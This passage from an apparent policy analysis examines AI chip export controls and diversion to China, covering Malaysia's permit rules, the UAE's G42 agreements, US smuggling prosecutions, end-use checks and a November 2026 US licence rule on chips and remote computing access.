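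Nvidia has given the most specific account of what was in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told a US Senate committee under oath that Nvidia staff visited the sites and found no evidence of diversion. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that under further questioning he described boxes of chips that Megaspeed hadn't yet installed. He said Nvidia's staff felt that Megaspeed was trying to keep some of these boxes from them, and that Nvidia's general counsel then stopped shipments to the company.

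If a customer refuses to open a box, Malaysian police can get a warrant, but a supplier can only stop selling to that customer. MITI officials had also visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry describes the visits as routine monitoring and has not reported a count of the chips.

### Chips that stay in Malaysia

The rule applies when a chip leaves or passes through Malaysia. If a company installs 5,000 chips in Johor and rents them all to a customer in Hangzhou, it never has to file the form. Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users, either.

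In one example of this gap, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate and Nvidia cloud partner, owned the building. Nvidia's contract terms for such partners go further than Malaysian law on this point. Teoh reports that partners must provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

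Remote access by Chinese companies was still largely lawful under US rules, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the July 2025 rule. But the lack of import records also weakens control over exports. If MITI knew that a company had imported 5,000 chips and had permits to export 1,000, inspectors could visit the data centre and look for the other 4,000. At present they would have to reconstruct the number of imports from customs declarations and suppliers' invoices. An import register would be a fairly small change and would make the export permit much easier to enforce.

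### Recognising a server at the port

An AI server looks much like any other server from the outside, and a customs officer may see only a crate and a description such as "computer parts". To tell whether the rule applies, the officer needs the chip model and its technical specifications. The ministry leaves most of this work to the exporter, who must supply the manufacturer's classification. Even some exporters may struggle to classify a product, which is presumably why the guideline includes an instruction to file the form anyway. The market analyst Stephen Innes told Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, that multinationals would probably find the rule manageable but that smaller local firms might have difficulty without good legal support.

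None of this identifies a server that someone has deliberately mislabelled. The ministry's list of warning signs might help more, because officers can check most of them from documents. It includes large orders from newly formed companies, shell companies as buyers, shipments to free zones with no clear onward destination, and orders for more chips than a data centre seems to need. I think the lack of records is a bigger problem than any lack of technical skill. An officer can learn to read a model number in an afternoon, but can't tell from it that the same machine arrived three months earlier with papers listing a data centre in Johor as its final destination.

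### Malaysia's response to the November 2026 US rule

When the United States announced its new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia in November 2026, the Malaysian government told data centre operators to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked Washington to clarify the licensing terms and the treatment of services to third parties. The treatment of these services matters a great deal because the data centre industry may do half its business with China.

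A week later, after the United States moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, Malaysia went beyond what US law required of it and advised data centre operators not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The listing alone does not shut down the companies' existing machines, but operators who follow Malaysia's advice might switch them off. This could create a new risk, because an evicted tenant has to put its servers somewhere, and the government would need to know where they went.

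Anwar has been more cautious about China. In his December speech he accepted an American condition that chips US companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He presented this as a matter of business, comparing it to a Saudi oil investor's demand that the oil be sent home for processing. He refused any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

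This answer fits chip factories better than data centres. The new US licence requirement covers chips sent to Malaysia but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It therefore applies to the Chinese, Malaysian and other foreign companies whose freedom to invest Anwar wants to protect. The requirement can work without Malaysia's agreement because the United States can refuse to allow the exports.

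The government has large economic interests in its relations with both the United States and China. In the first nine months of 2026, American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment in Malaysia, and Chinese companies for about RM38 billion. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of financing deals for planned data centres until Washington's position was clear. One of them said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". The risk of losing financing may give a data centre company in Johor a stronger reason to check its customers than a RM20 million fine.

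## The United Arab Emirates: chips in exchange for security conditions

The United Arab Emirates had to agree to conditions before it received AI chips in large numbers. Since the second round of US controls in October 2023, advanced chips going there have generally needed an American licence, whoever the buyer was. The United States enforced no such general requirement for Singapore or Malaysia until November 2026, so it had leverage over the Emirates that it lacked over those two countries.

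The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. This makes it hard to separate the customer from the government in the largest deals.

### G42's break with China and the Microsoft assurances

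US officials feared that American technology would reach China through G42 because the company used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and held stakes in Chinese technology firms. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. A month later the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List. In February 2024 Xiao said the company had sold its Chinese investments.

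Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances but have not published the full text. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

This made an American company partly responsible for monitoring an Emirati one. Microsoft could see more of G42's work than an official on an annual visit could, and it had a reason to be strict because its plans in the Emirates depended on American export licences. But it also owned part of G42, so exposing a breach would have hurt its own investment.

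Despite the assurances, the State Department was still hinting in 2025 at concerns over technology transfers to the Emirates. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may have been a reason.

### The May 2025 agreement and the chips delivered since

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, about three and a half times Malaysia's current data centre capacity. G42 is building the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). The first stage is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

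KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, another Reuters report, cites sources who said the Emirates could be allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The White House and Commerce Department statements did not include this figure. Actual approvals have been much smaller. The first licences under the agreement left out G42, according to Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. Just Security doesn't specify whether that number was for each company or for both together, but it says the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. A Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so each company was probably allowed 35,000.

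| Date | Approval | Chips approved | Chips delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | Enough for the fleet in the next column | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s, by Microsoft's account |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | No public total |
| November 2025 | G42 | Probably up to 35,000 Blackwells | A "first batch" by July 2026, size unpublished |
| July 2026 | The Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies | No limit | No public total |

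The A100, an older Nvidia chip, has a little under a third of an H100's computing power, and a Blackwell has about 2.5 times as much as an H100. The approvals that state a number of chips therefore total roughly 115,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled to China in 2025 alone is about four times that.

Construction is now ahead of publicly reported chip deliveries. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, a G42 company, has finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and is starting to commission them. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that Khazna is about to deliver a 100-megawatt centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate. At Just Security's ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the two campus buildings could hold about 70,000 chips, twice G42's November 2025 allowance.

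### Public conditions and reported ones

The *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, published by the US Department of Commerce, is four short paragraphs long. Most of the detailed conditions are in licences and contracts that neither government has released.

| Subject | On the public record | Only reported, or undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the data centres | The companies named in the July 2026 rule | A plan to give G42 a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year and US companies the rest |
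| Screening of customers | A general promise in 2025 to check who uses the computing power | The tests a customer must pass, and the limits on Chinese users in earlier licences |
| Physical security | "Robust US security standards" | The standards themselves |
| Re-export | US re-export law, and an Emirati promise of strong protections against diversion | Any further limits in individual licences |
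| Investment | US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates | How much the Emirates had to invest before each approval |
| Relations with China | Nothing specific in the framework | A promise to cut AI ties with China |

The investment terms are the most concrete, and they are unrelated to diversion. The Emirates has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US economy over ten years, and the UAE Embassy in Washington describes a progress report that put the country well ahead of its first-year targets. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 chips only after pressing the Emirates to fulfill its investment pledges. If so, at least one approval depended on investment as well as security.

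The framework required a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens ‘Ironclad’ Partnership* (2026) describes a meeting in Washington as the group's first, and Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) dates it to 26 March 2026, ten months after the agreement. Officials may have been in touch earlier, but this is a slow start for the only monitoring body mentioned in the public text.

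### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The approval for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned companies or contractors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, still needs licences, but the Bureau of Industry and Security intends to review its applications favourably.

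Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. The exemption applies only when both the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. If G42 sold 500 servers to a trader in Dubai, the sale would need a licence, as would a shipment of the same servers to Shenzhen. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that the general US bans on certain uses and users still apply to approved companies.

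The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau extends them. Both must "become U.S. companies" by then to avoid reapplying. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would give US regulators more power over the company, but they would still need another way to find out where its servers were.

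Just Security argues that the rule removed the security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on Chinese remote access, because those conditions were terms of licences that G42 no longer needs. The separate US rule of November 2026 on remote access may have restored some of the limits on Chinese users. The loss of the physical security and reporting terms matters more. G42 had received only a first batch of chips by July 2026, so if Just Security is right, most of the chips for the campus will arrive under looser terms than that batch did, even though the Emirates negotiated before receiving chips at scale.

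Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, disputes this kind of criticism, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and saying the change would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has also built its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which, according to UAE Preferred, puts safeguards into the computing architecture itself. G42 may well keep using this system, but a safeguard is weaker when a company doesn't have to keep it to receive its next shipment.

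### Whether the threat of withdrawal works

Defenders of the bargain argue that access to chips gives a hub a lasting reason to comply, because the United States can withdraw it. The incentive ought to be strong here, since a company that diverted a few thousand servers would risk losing a far larger supply. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the full campus would need about 1.75 million, and G42's November 2025 allowance is 2% of that. Chips also age quickly, so even a full data centre needs new ones every few years.

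The record before 2025 supports the argument. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments while seeking American technology, at a time when it had few advanced American chips to lose. Fines under Singapore's or Malaysia's law would not have persuaded a company to change its suppliers in this way.

The July 2026 rule is harder to explain as a reward for enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions an Emirati commitment to prevent diversion but gives no results, such as completed inspections or seized servers. It emphasizes the military partnership more, including Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) likewise links the decision to the country's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. Just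 Security found no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on China. It also notes that Trump's family has financial ties to Tahnoun, who bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. It says these ties may have helped, but offers no proof.

Giving a government chips for helping in a war encourages it to be a useful ally, but not to inspect data centres. The government may also doubt that the United States would cut off an ally over a few missing racks of chips. Washington also has more to lose from withdrawing access now that American companies are partners in the campus. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) puts Microsoft's commitment to the country at $15 billion. G42's approval expires in April 2027. If the Bureau renews it without publishing anything about the company's compliance,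 the threat of withdrawal will look weaker.

### Counting chips at a few large sites

The other main defence is that a few guarded sites are easier to watch than many small buyers, which is clearly true when it comes to counting chips. If the first two buildings held 70,000 chips in racks of 72, there would be fewer than 1,000 racks, and a small team could check them against a list of serial numbers in a few days. To count the chips held by the scattered shell companies in CNAS's model, an inspector would first have to find the companies.

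War has weakened the argument somewhat. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a potential target. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, and officials are considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says the work is going ahead as planned. Even a dozen sites would be far easier to inspect than Singapore's trading firms, but outsiders would find it harder to estimate the capacity of a buried data centre from satellite images. The July 2026 rule leaves the address column for G42 and Core42 blank, so the public text doesn't tie their chips to particular buildings.

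As with Megaspeed, someone also has to read the customer contracts and access logs, and it isn't clear who does. The United States has an export control officer in the UAE. In March 2026 G42 and its American partners were "exploring" a common operating picture, presumably a shared display of what the chips are doing. This system would be a large improvement on occasional visits if US officials could see it and G42 couldn't edit it, but neither government has said that it is running.

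Emirati officials could do the checking themselves, but Tahnoun is the national security adviser and also controls G42, so an inspector who found servers missing there would be reporting on a senior official's company. Singapore's police, by contrast, were dealing with a private company when they investigated Aperia. A government with this much control over a company can also stop diversion quickly, but outsiders have to trust that it wants to.

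### Dubai's traders and relations with China

The deal with G42 does not cover most of the country's trade. Dubai is a re-export centre whose traders supplied the Khan nuclear network and, more recently, Russia. The July 2026 rule describes the Emirates as a "critical global commercial and logistics hub" whose transport links illicit networks may try to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (October 2025) included one entry in the Emirates, 19 in China and nine in Turkey.

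A Dubai trader can't lawfully buy restricted chips without a licence, but a smuggler could bring servers into Dubai under a false description. G42's compliance with its security conditions would not prevent this. There is little public evidence that this happens on a large scale with AI chips. The two largest known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, centre on South-East Asia, though smugglers may have found it easier to operate there.

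The Emirates' close relations with China create a different risk. The country reportedly agreed to cut AI ties with China but not trade in general, and members of Congress have repeated US intelligence warnings about the wider relationship. A Chinese company with an office in Dubai might also rent computing power through an Emirati subsidiary, and a screening system that checked only the customer's local registration would miss the Chinese parent. The headquarters test is meant to catch this, but the data centre's operator has to apply it.

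### Whether the model suits Singapore

In Singapore the state is not the main buyer, and thousands of private firms trade there. The Bureau expected its July 2026 changes to save only about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods, which suggests it was dealing with few buyers in the Emirates. A comparable list for Singapore would be easy to write for large cloud companies but much harder for resellers, which are the firms most likely to sell a server on.

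The approved list is also limited to final recipients and end users in the Emirates, where the chips are supposed to stay. But much of what customers buy through Singapore goes to other countries, as the servers in the Aperia and Megaspeed investigations did. A similar list for Singapore would have to cover each company's data centres abroad as well as the company itself, and American inspectors would need Malaysia's permission to visit those in Malaysia.

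The incentives also differ, because G42 would lose its supply if it diverted chips, while a small Singapore trader might make a quick profit and close the company. Tighter licensing would then fall on every lawful buyer in the country. Threatening Singapore's access would therefore put more pressure on the government than on the smuggler, and it would work only if the government then used its own laws against traders. AI chips are not on Singapore's control list, so the government would have to change those laws or keep relying on fraud charges.

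Part of the Emirati model suits Singapore's policy. Large companies could accept audits, customer screening and serial-number checks as conditions of American supply, and Singapore wouldn't have to enforce a unilateral control itself. The licence requirement of November 2026 lets Washington set such conditions in Singapore, as it had long been able to do in the Emirates. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as a template for other partners. A Singaporean version would lack the $1.4 trillion pledge and the military alliance, so it would have to rest on something else, most obviously proof that Singapore's companies still have the chips they bought.

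## US enforcement abroad: prosecutions, end-use checks and the November 2026 licence rule

The United States can act without waiting for Singapore or Malaysia. American prosecutors can charge people who send restricted chips to China, wherever the servers were made, and American officials can visit buyers abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a US licence to ship most advanced chips to five countries that Washington regards as diversion risks. These measures depend less on a hub's own laws than Singapore's fraud cases do, but they still need some help from the hub.

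### Prosecutions in American courts

In the largest known case, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people in March 2026. They allege that servers with restricted chips passed through Southeast Asia to China and that the defendants concealed the destination. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers reached China, which would be roughly 20,000 chips at about $25,000 per H100. The top of Epoch AI's range for the case, $2.5 billion, would correspond to about 100,000 chips. US authorities have announced arrests, but the charges have not been proven.

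The main strength of US prosecutions is that they can reach the supplier, whose staff approved the order and received the end-user statement. Supermicro is an American company, so US investigators can use American courts to obtain its emails, sales records and staff testimony. Singapore's police, by contrast, spent more than a year asking for information about the same company.

In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Departments of Commerce and Justice reported charges against 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The count does not represent convictions. The departments also reported that monetary penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. The penalty total covers all controlled products, and one large settlement can change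 it greatly, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement.

A few organisers probably account for much of the smuggling, since two cases make up nearly 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of public allegations. Seventeen defendants is a small number if Epoch AI is right that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips. Charging them could still matter more than one would expect from so few people, provided they include the main organisers.

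American prosecutors have more trouble with a trader who lives in a hub and has no reason to visit the United States. They would need the hub to extradite him, and extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A trader in Singapore who lied to Dell about the end user has probably committed a crime in both. But because of the gap in Singapore's control list, a trader who openly re-exported a server without an American licence may have broken only American law, and Singapore might have no basis to prosecute or extradite him.

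A prosecution also comes too late to recover the chips. Epoch AI counts the Supermicro servers among the diversions of 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026. By then, a buyer in China could have used the servers for months.

### End-use checks and the host's consent

An end-use check can reveal sooner that servers are missing. If an American official can't find machines on the supplier's list, investigators can ask where they went while the people who know are still in the country.

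The official needs the host's consent because one state may not exercise police powers on another's territory without permission. US law may still apply to a server in Johor, but an American officer there can't force open a door, seize a phone or make a manager answer questions.

A company that refuses an end-use visit risks being put on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Unverified List of foreign parties whose reliability it couldn't confirm. Exporters can't use licence exceptions when they sell to listed parties. This threat works on a data centre that needs new chips every few years, but it has little effect on a shell company set up for one order, which can simply close.

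Staffing is the other limit on end-use checks. Suppose an officer completes two checks a week, including travel, interviews and reports, or about 100 a year. If all 117 data centre projects Malaysia has approved were built, that officer couldn't visit each of them once in a year. The same officer might also be responsible for several countries, and for machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips. Ten officers could routinely visit large data centres, but they would still need a tip or a customs record to find small resellers.

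Even a careful visit shows only where the servers were that day. The host government usually has to know about it beforehand, and if the company also knows, it has time to prepare. To learn who has been using the servers, the officer also needs rental contracts and access logs, which the company may need its customers' permission to show. Lawrence Wong's offer to facilitate American checks in Singapore would help most if it included access to these documents as well as the server room.

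### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule applies earlier, because a supplier who needs a licence must identify the buyer to the US government before the chips leave. It contains two licence requirements, and a shipment can fall under either or both.

| | Destination control | Data centre control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it applies | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Worldwide |
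| What needs a licence | Sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one | Supplying chips to a data centre that will give customers from China and other listed countries more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Main exclusion | Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the supplier files reports | Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos |
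| Existing services | No special deadline | 90 days to obtain a licence |

The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. The data centre control also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in a listed country. Most of the affected customers are presumably Chinese, so the examples below use Chinese companies.

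A supplier needs a licence if a German company orders 20 servers for its office in Singapore, but not if Microsoft orders the same servers for the same building, although the supplier then has to report the transaction. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, these reports are monthly. American companies are still subject to the data centre control, which would apply if Microsoft planned to rent a large cluster in Singapore to a Chinese company.

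That control depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier can't avoid the control by not asking about tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so a Malaysian subsidiary with a parent in Hangzhou counts as Chinese.

The control can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Johor buys servers for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, its owner or operator must get a licence once the rental passes the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original purchase, and that putting the chips inside a foreign-made product doesn't exempt them.

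This is a large change in how the United States treats cloud computing. The law firm Wiley Rein's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations. The firm concludes that the controls did not previously bar remote access from countries to which the chips could not be exported. A data centre operator therefore had good reason to think these rentals were lawful.

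### The dates and the 90-day term

The Bureau released the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime.

Press accounts differ on who gets the 90-day period. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says it covers companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The rule's text gives it only to data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other covered companies before the rule was published. An exporter who relied on Johnson's account could break the law by shipping a server to a Malaysian company in January without a licence.

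Goods already in transit have a shorter allowance, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day clause. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 21 December. The 90 days for existing data centre services end on 17 February 2027.

An operator that has not obtained a licence by 17 February must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will consider applications case by case, so some of these services may continue. But if an application is still pending on that date, the operator will have to choose between disconnecting a major customer and risking its future supply of chips.

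The threat is about future supply because the United States has little direct control over machines already running in Malaysia. A company planning to expand therefore has a stronger reason to comply than one that expects never to buy another American chip, at least until the second company's machines need repair.

### How many chips reach the 12,000,000 threshold

The formula for a chip's TPP is:

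TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The legal definition counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. It uses the chip's theoretical maximum and takes the highest result if the chip can work at several bit lengths. For an H100 working at 16 bits, the sum is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing the threshold by this gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3

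So the limit allows at most 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200s, which are Blackwell chips, each perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the eight-chip server version.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Full eight-chip servers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Ninety-five H100 servers hold 760 chips, which would cost about $19 million at $25,000 each and draw about 1 megawatt. A small company would rent far less to run a chatbot, but a cluster of this size is small for the industry. Industry estimates suggest that data centres using around 700 megawatts in Malaysia serve the Chinese market. That would be enough power for more than 600 such clusters if all of it ran H100s.

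The limit applies to a data centre or to a group of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A company with 60 H100 servers in each of two buildings in Johor would be over the limit if the buildings were linked, but might not be if they were unconnected.

An operator could therefore try to split a Chinese customer's servers between separate sites. This would hurt a company training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would hurt a company that only runs a finished model much less, since separate clusters can answer different users. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may move training to China and run their models overseas. That would be a partial success for the Bureau, whose stated aim is to stop companies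 from using these chips to train advanced models, though the Bureau also mentions running such models as a danger.

An inspector can't apply the threshold just by counting chips, because it depends on how many of them Chinese customers use. A building with 1,000 H100s would be within the limit if Chinese customers used 700 of them and over it if they used 800. The limit also doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips, because TPP measures speed rather than total work. Renting 750 H100s for a year provides far more computing than renting 800 for a week, but only the shorter rental exceeds the threshold.

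### The threat to countries that tolerate evasion

The rule also targets governments. The Commerce Department says it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider restricting imports from them, requiring more licences for chips or downgrading their status under US export controls. It could also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

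For Singapore, import restrictions could be much more expensive than losing some chips, because its trade is three times its GDP and most of it has nothing to do with AI. The threat could persuade a government that has been ignoring evasion to investigate it, but would have less effect on a government that can't get the evidence. If Singapore's police fail to prove a case because they never received the Supermicro information they requested, a penalty for tolerating evasion would punish Singapore partly for an American failure to share information.

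The rule's summary contains no test for telling these situations apart. Commerce could make the threat more useful by publishing one, perhaps based on whether a government investigates tips, answers requests for records, allows inspections and charges people when there is enough evidence. A hub would then know what it had to do, and Washington would find it harder to use an accusation of tolerance as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute.

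### The case for the rule

The best argument for the data centre control is that it makes the rules more consistent. Before November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy 1,000 H100s could often rent them in Malaysia and train the same model. In its press release, BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. If the controls are meant to limit Chinese computing power and not just ownership of hardware, it made little sense to leave out rentals.

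The case for the destination control rests on evidence that chips physically pass through the region. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. As with the Malaysian figures, part of this gap arises because China records where a server was made. The gap shows that many servers take an indirect route, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

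Their price evidence is stronger. They calculate that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these machines probably contained AI chips. But an average isn't enough to identify the chip model or prove that a particular sale lacked a licence.

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. This is well above Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 but within its range, and SemiAnalysis may be including chips that arrived in 2026. SemiAnalysis reserves much of its data for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't check its estimate the way they can check Epoch AI's.

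A licence requirement can also work without any change in Singaporean or Malaysian law. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro have to comply because the United States can punish them directly. A buyer can still lie on an application, but would then be lying to the US government as well as to a salesperson. US officials can attach conditions to a licence and keep a list of where chips should be, which Malaysia's permit records don't provide.

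Suppliers reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. No prosecution has had such a quick effect, though a halt like this also stops lawful shipments.

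### Objections to the country list and the American exclusion

The choice of countries is open to question, because C4ADS traced shipments of restricted chips through Malaysia, India and Vietnam, but the list of five leaves out India and Vietnam. Some countries outside the five already face licence requirements under older US country groups, which makes the list less arbitrary than it looks. Smugglers can still move their purchases to a country where no licence is required. Commerce can add countries later, but probably only some months after smugglers start using them.

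Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States itself are the largest source of diverted chips. They don't publish enough evidence to establish this, but if they are right, a list of five foreign countries leaves out the largest source. They also point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. This is a gap in the policy, because the company's training run could use just as much computing power in Texas as in Johor.

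The exclusion for US-headquartered companies means that buyers in the same market face different rules. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that it could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. A Thai competitor with better security and no Chinese customers would still have to wait for a licence while Amazon received its servers. Some Thai customers would presumably choose the company that could promise a delivery date.

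A reasonable enforcement argument for the exclusion is that US courts can reach an American parent company's assets and executives, and its supplier must report the shipments. But the location of a company's headquarters is not a reliable sign of its honesty. The defendants in the largest smuggling case worked for or with an American company. It would be better to judge companies by what they can prove about their chips and customers, though the Bureau would need more staff to do this.

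Factories must presume that certain advanced chips they make for an unapproved designer are restricted AI chips. The rule also removes some of the ways to overcome this presumption for chip designers in the five countries. A start-up in Singapore that designs its own processor could therefore find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan, even if it has never handled an Nvidia product.

### Licensing workload and lost goodwill

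The Bureau will have to process applications for buyers that didn't previously need licences, including local cloud companies, universities and subsidiaries of European firms. It expected its July 2026 changes for the United Arab Emirates to save about 50 applications a year. If each of Malaysia's 117 data centre projects needed just one licence, they would add more than twice that number. The American exclusion reduces the total, since large US cloud companies are among the biggest buyers.

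Applications for Chinese customers will be harder to judge than most. Officials may have to trace ownership through several companies, decide whether two buildings are linked and check whether what a customer calls a recommender system is one. They have little time to learn from the public comments, because the 90-day term ends 29 days after the comment period. A slow decision has the same effect on a data centre as a temporary refusal, because its operator has to pay for the building and the loan while the racks stand empty.

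The way the government made the rule has also drawn complaints. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) criticised the Biden administration for producing the AI Diffusion Rule "without formal industry consultation". The Trump administration has now used the same type of rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one.

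Johnson describes the Commerce Department as rushing, but The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* calls the rule "long-awaited" and adds that it could help the department push back on criticism. There was also a reason not to give notice of the terms, since some companies would have used two months' warning to ship as many servers as they could before the rule took effect.

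The loss of goodwill may last longer. Singapore had prosecuted Aperia's officers and joined the Megaspeed check, and Malaysia had introduced its own permit rule for chips. Both ended up on the same list as countries that had done less, with the same licence requirement. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, received easier treatment in July 2026 for reasons that had more to do with investment and the war with Iran than with enforcement. A government comparing these outcomes could conclude that enforcement at home does little to improve its access to chips.

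### What chip sellers have done since

Some sellers are now stricter than the rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have told neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, that they won't supply chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half of capacity. The rule still allows rentals below the threshold without a data centre licence, as well as commercial recommender systems. But a seller may find it safer to refuse the business than to have to prove that a rental of 700 chips never grew to 800.

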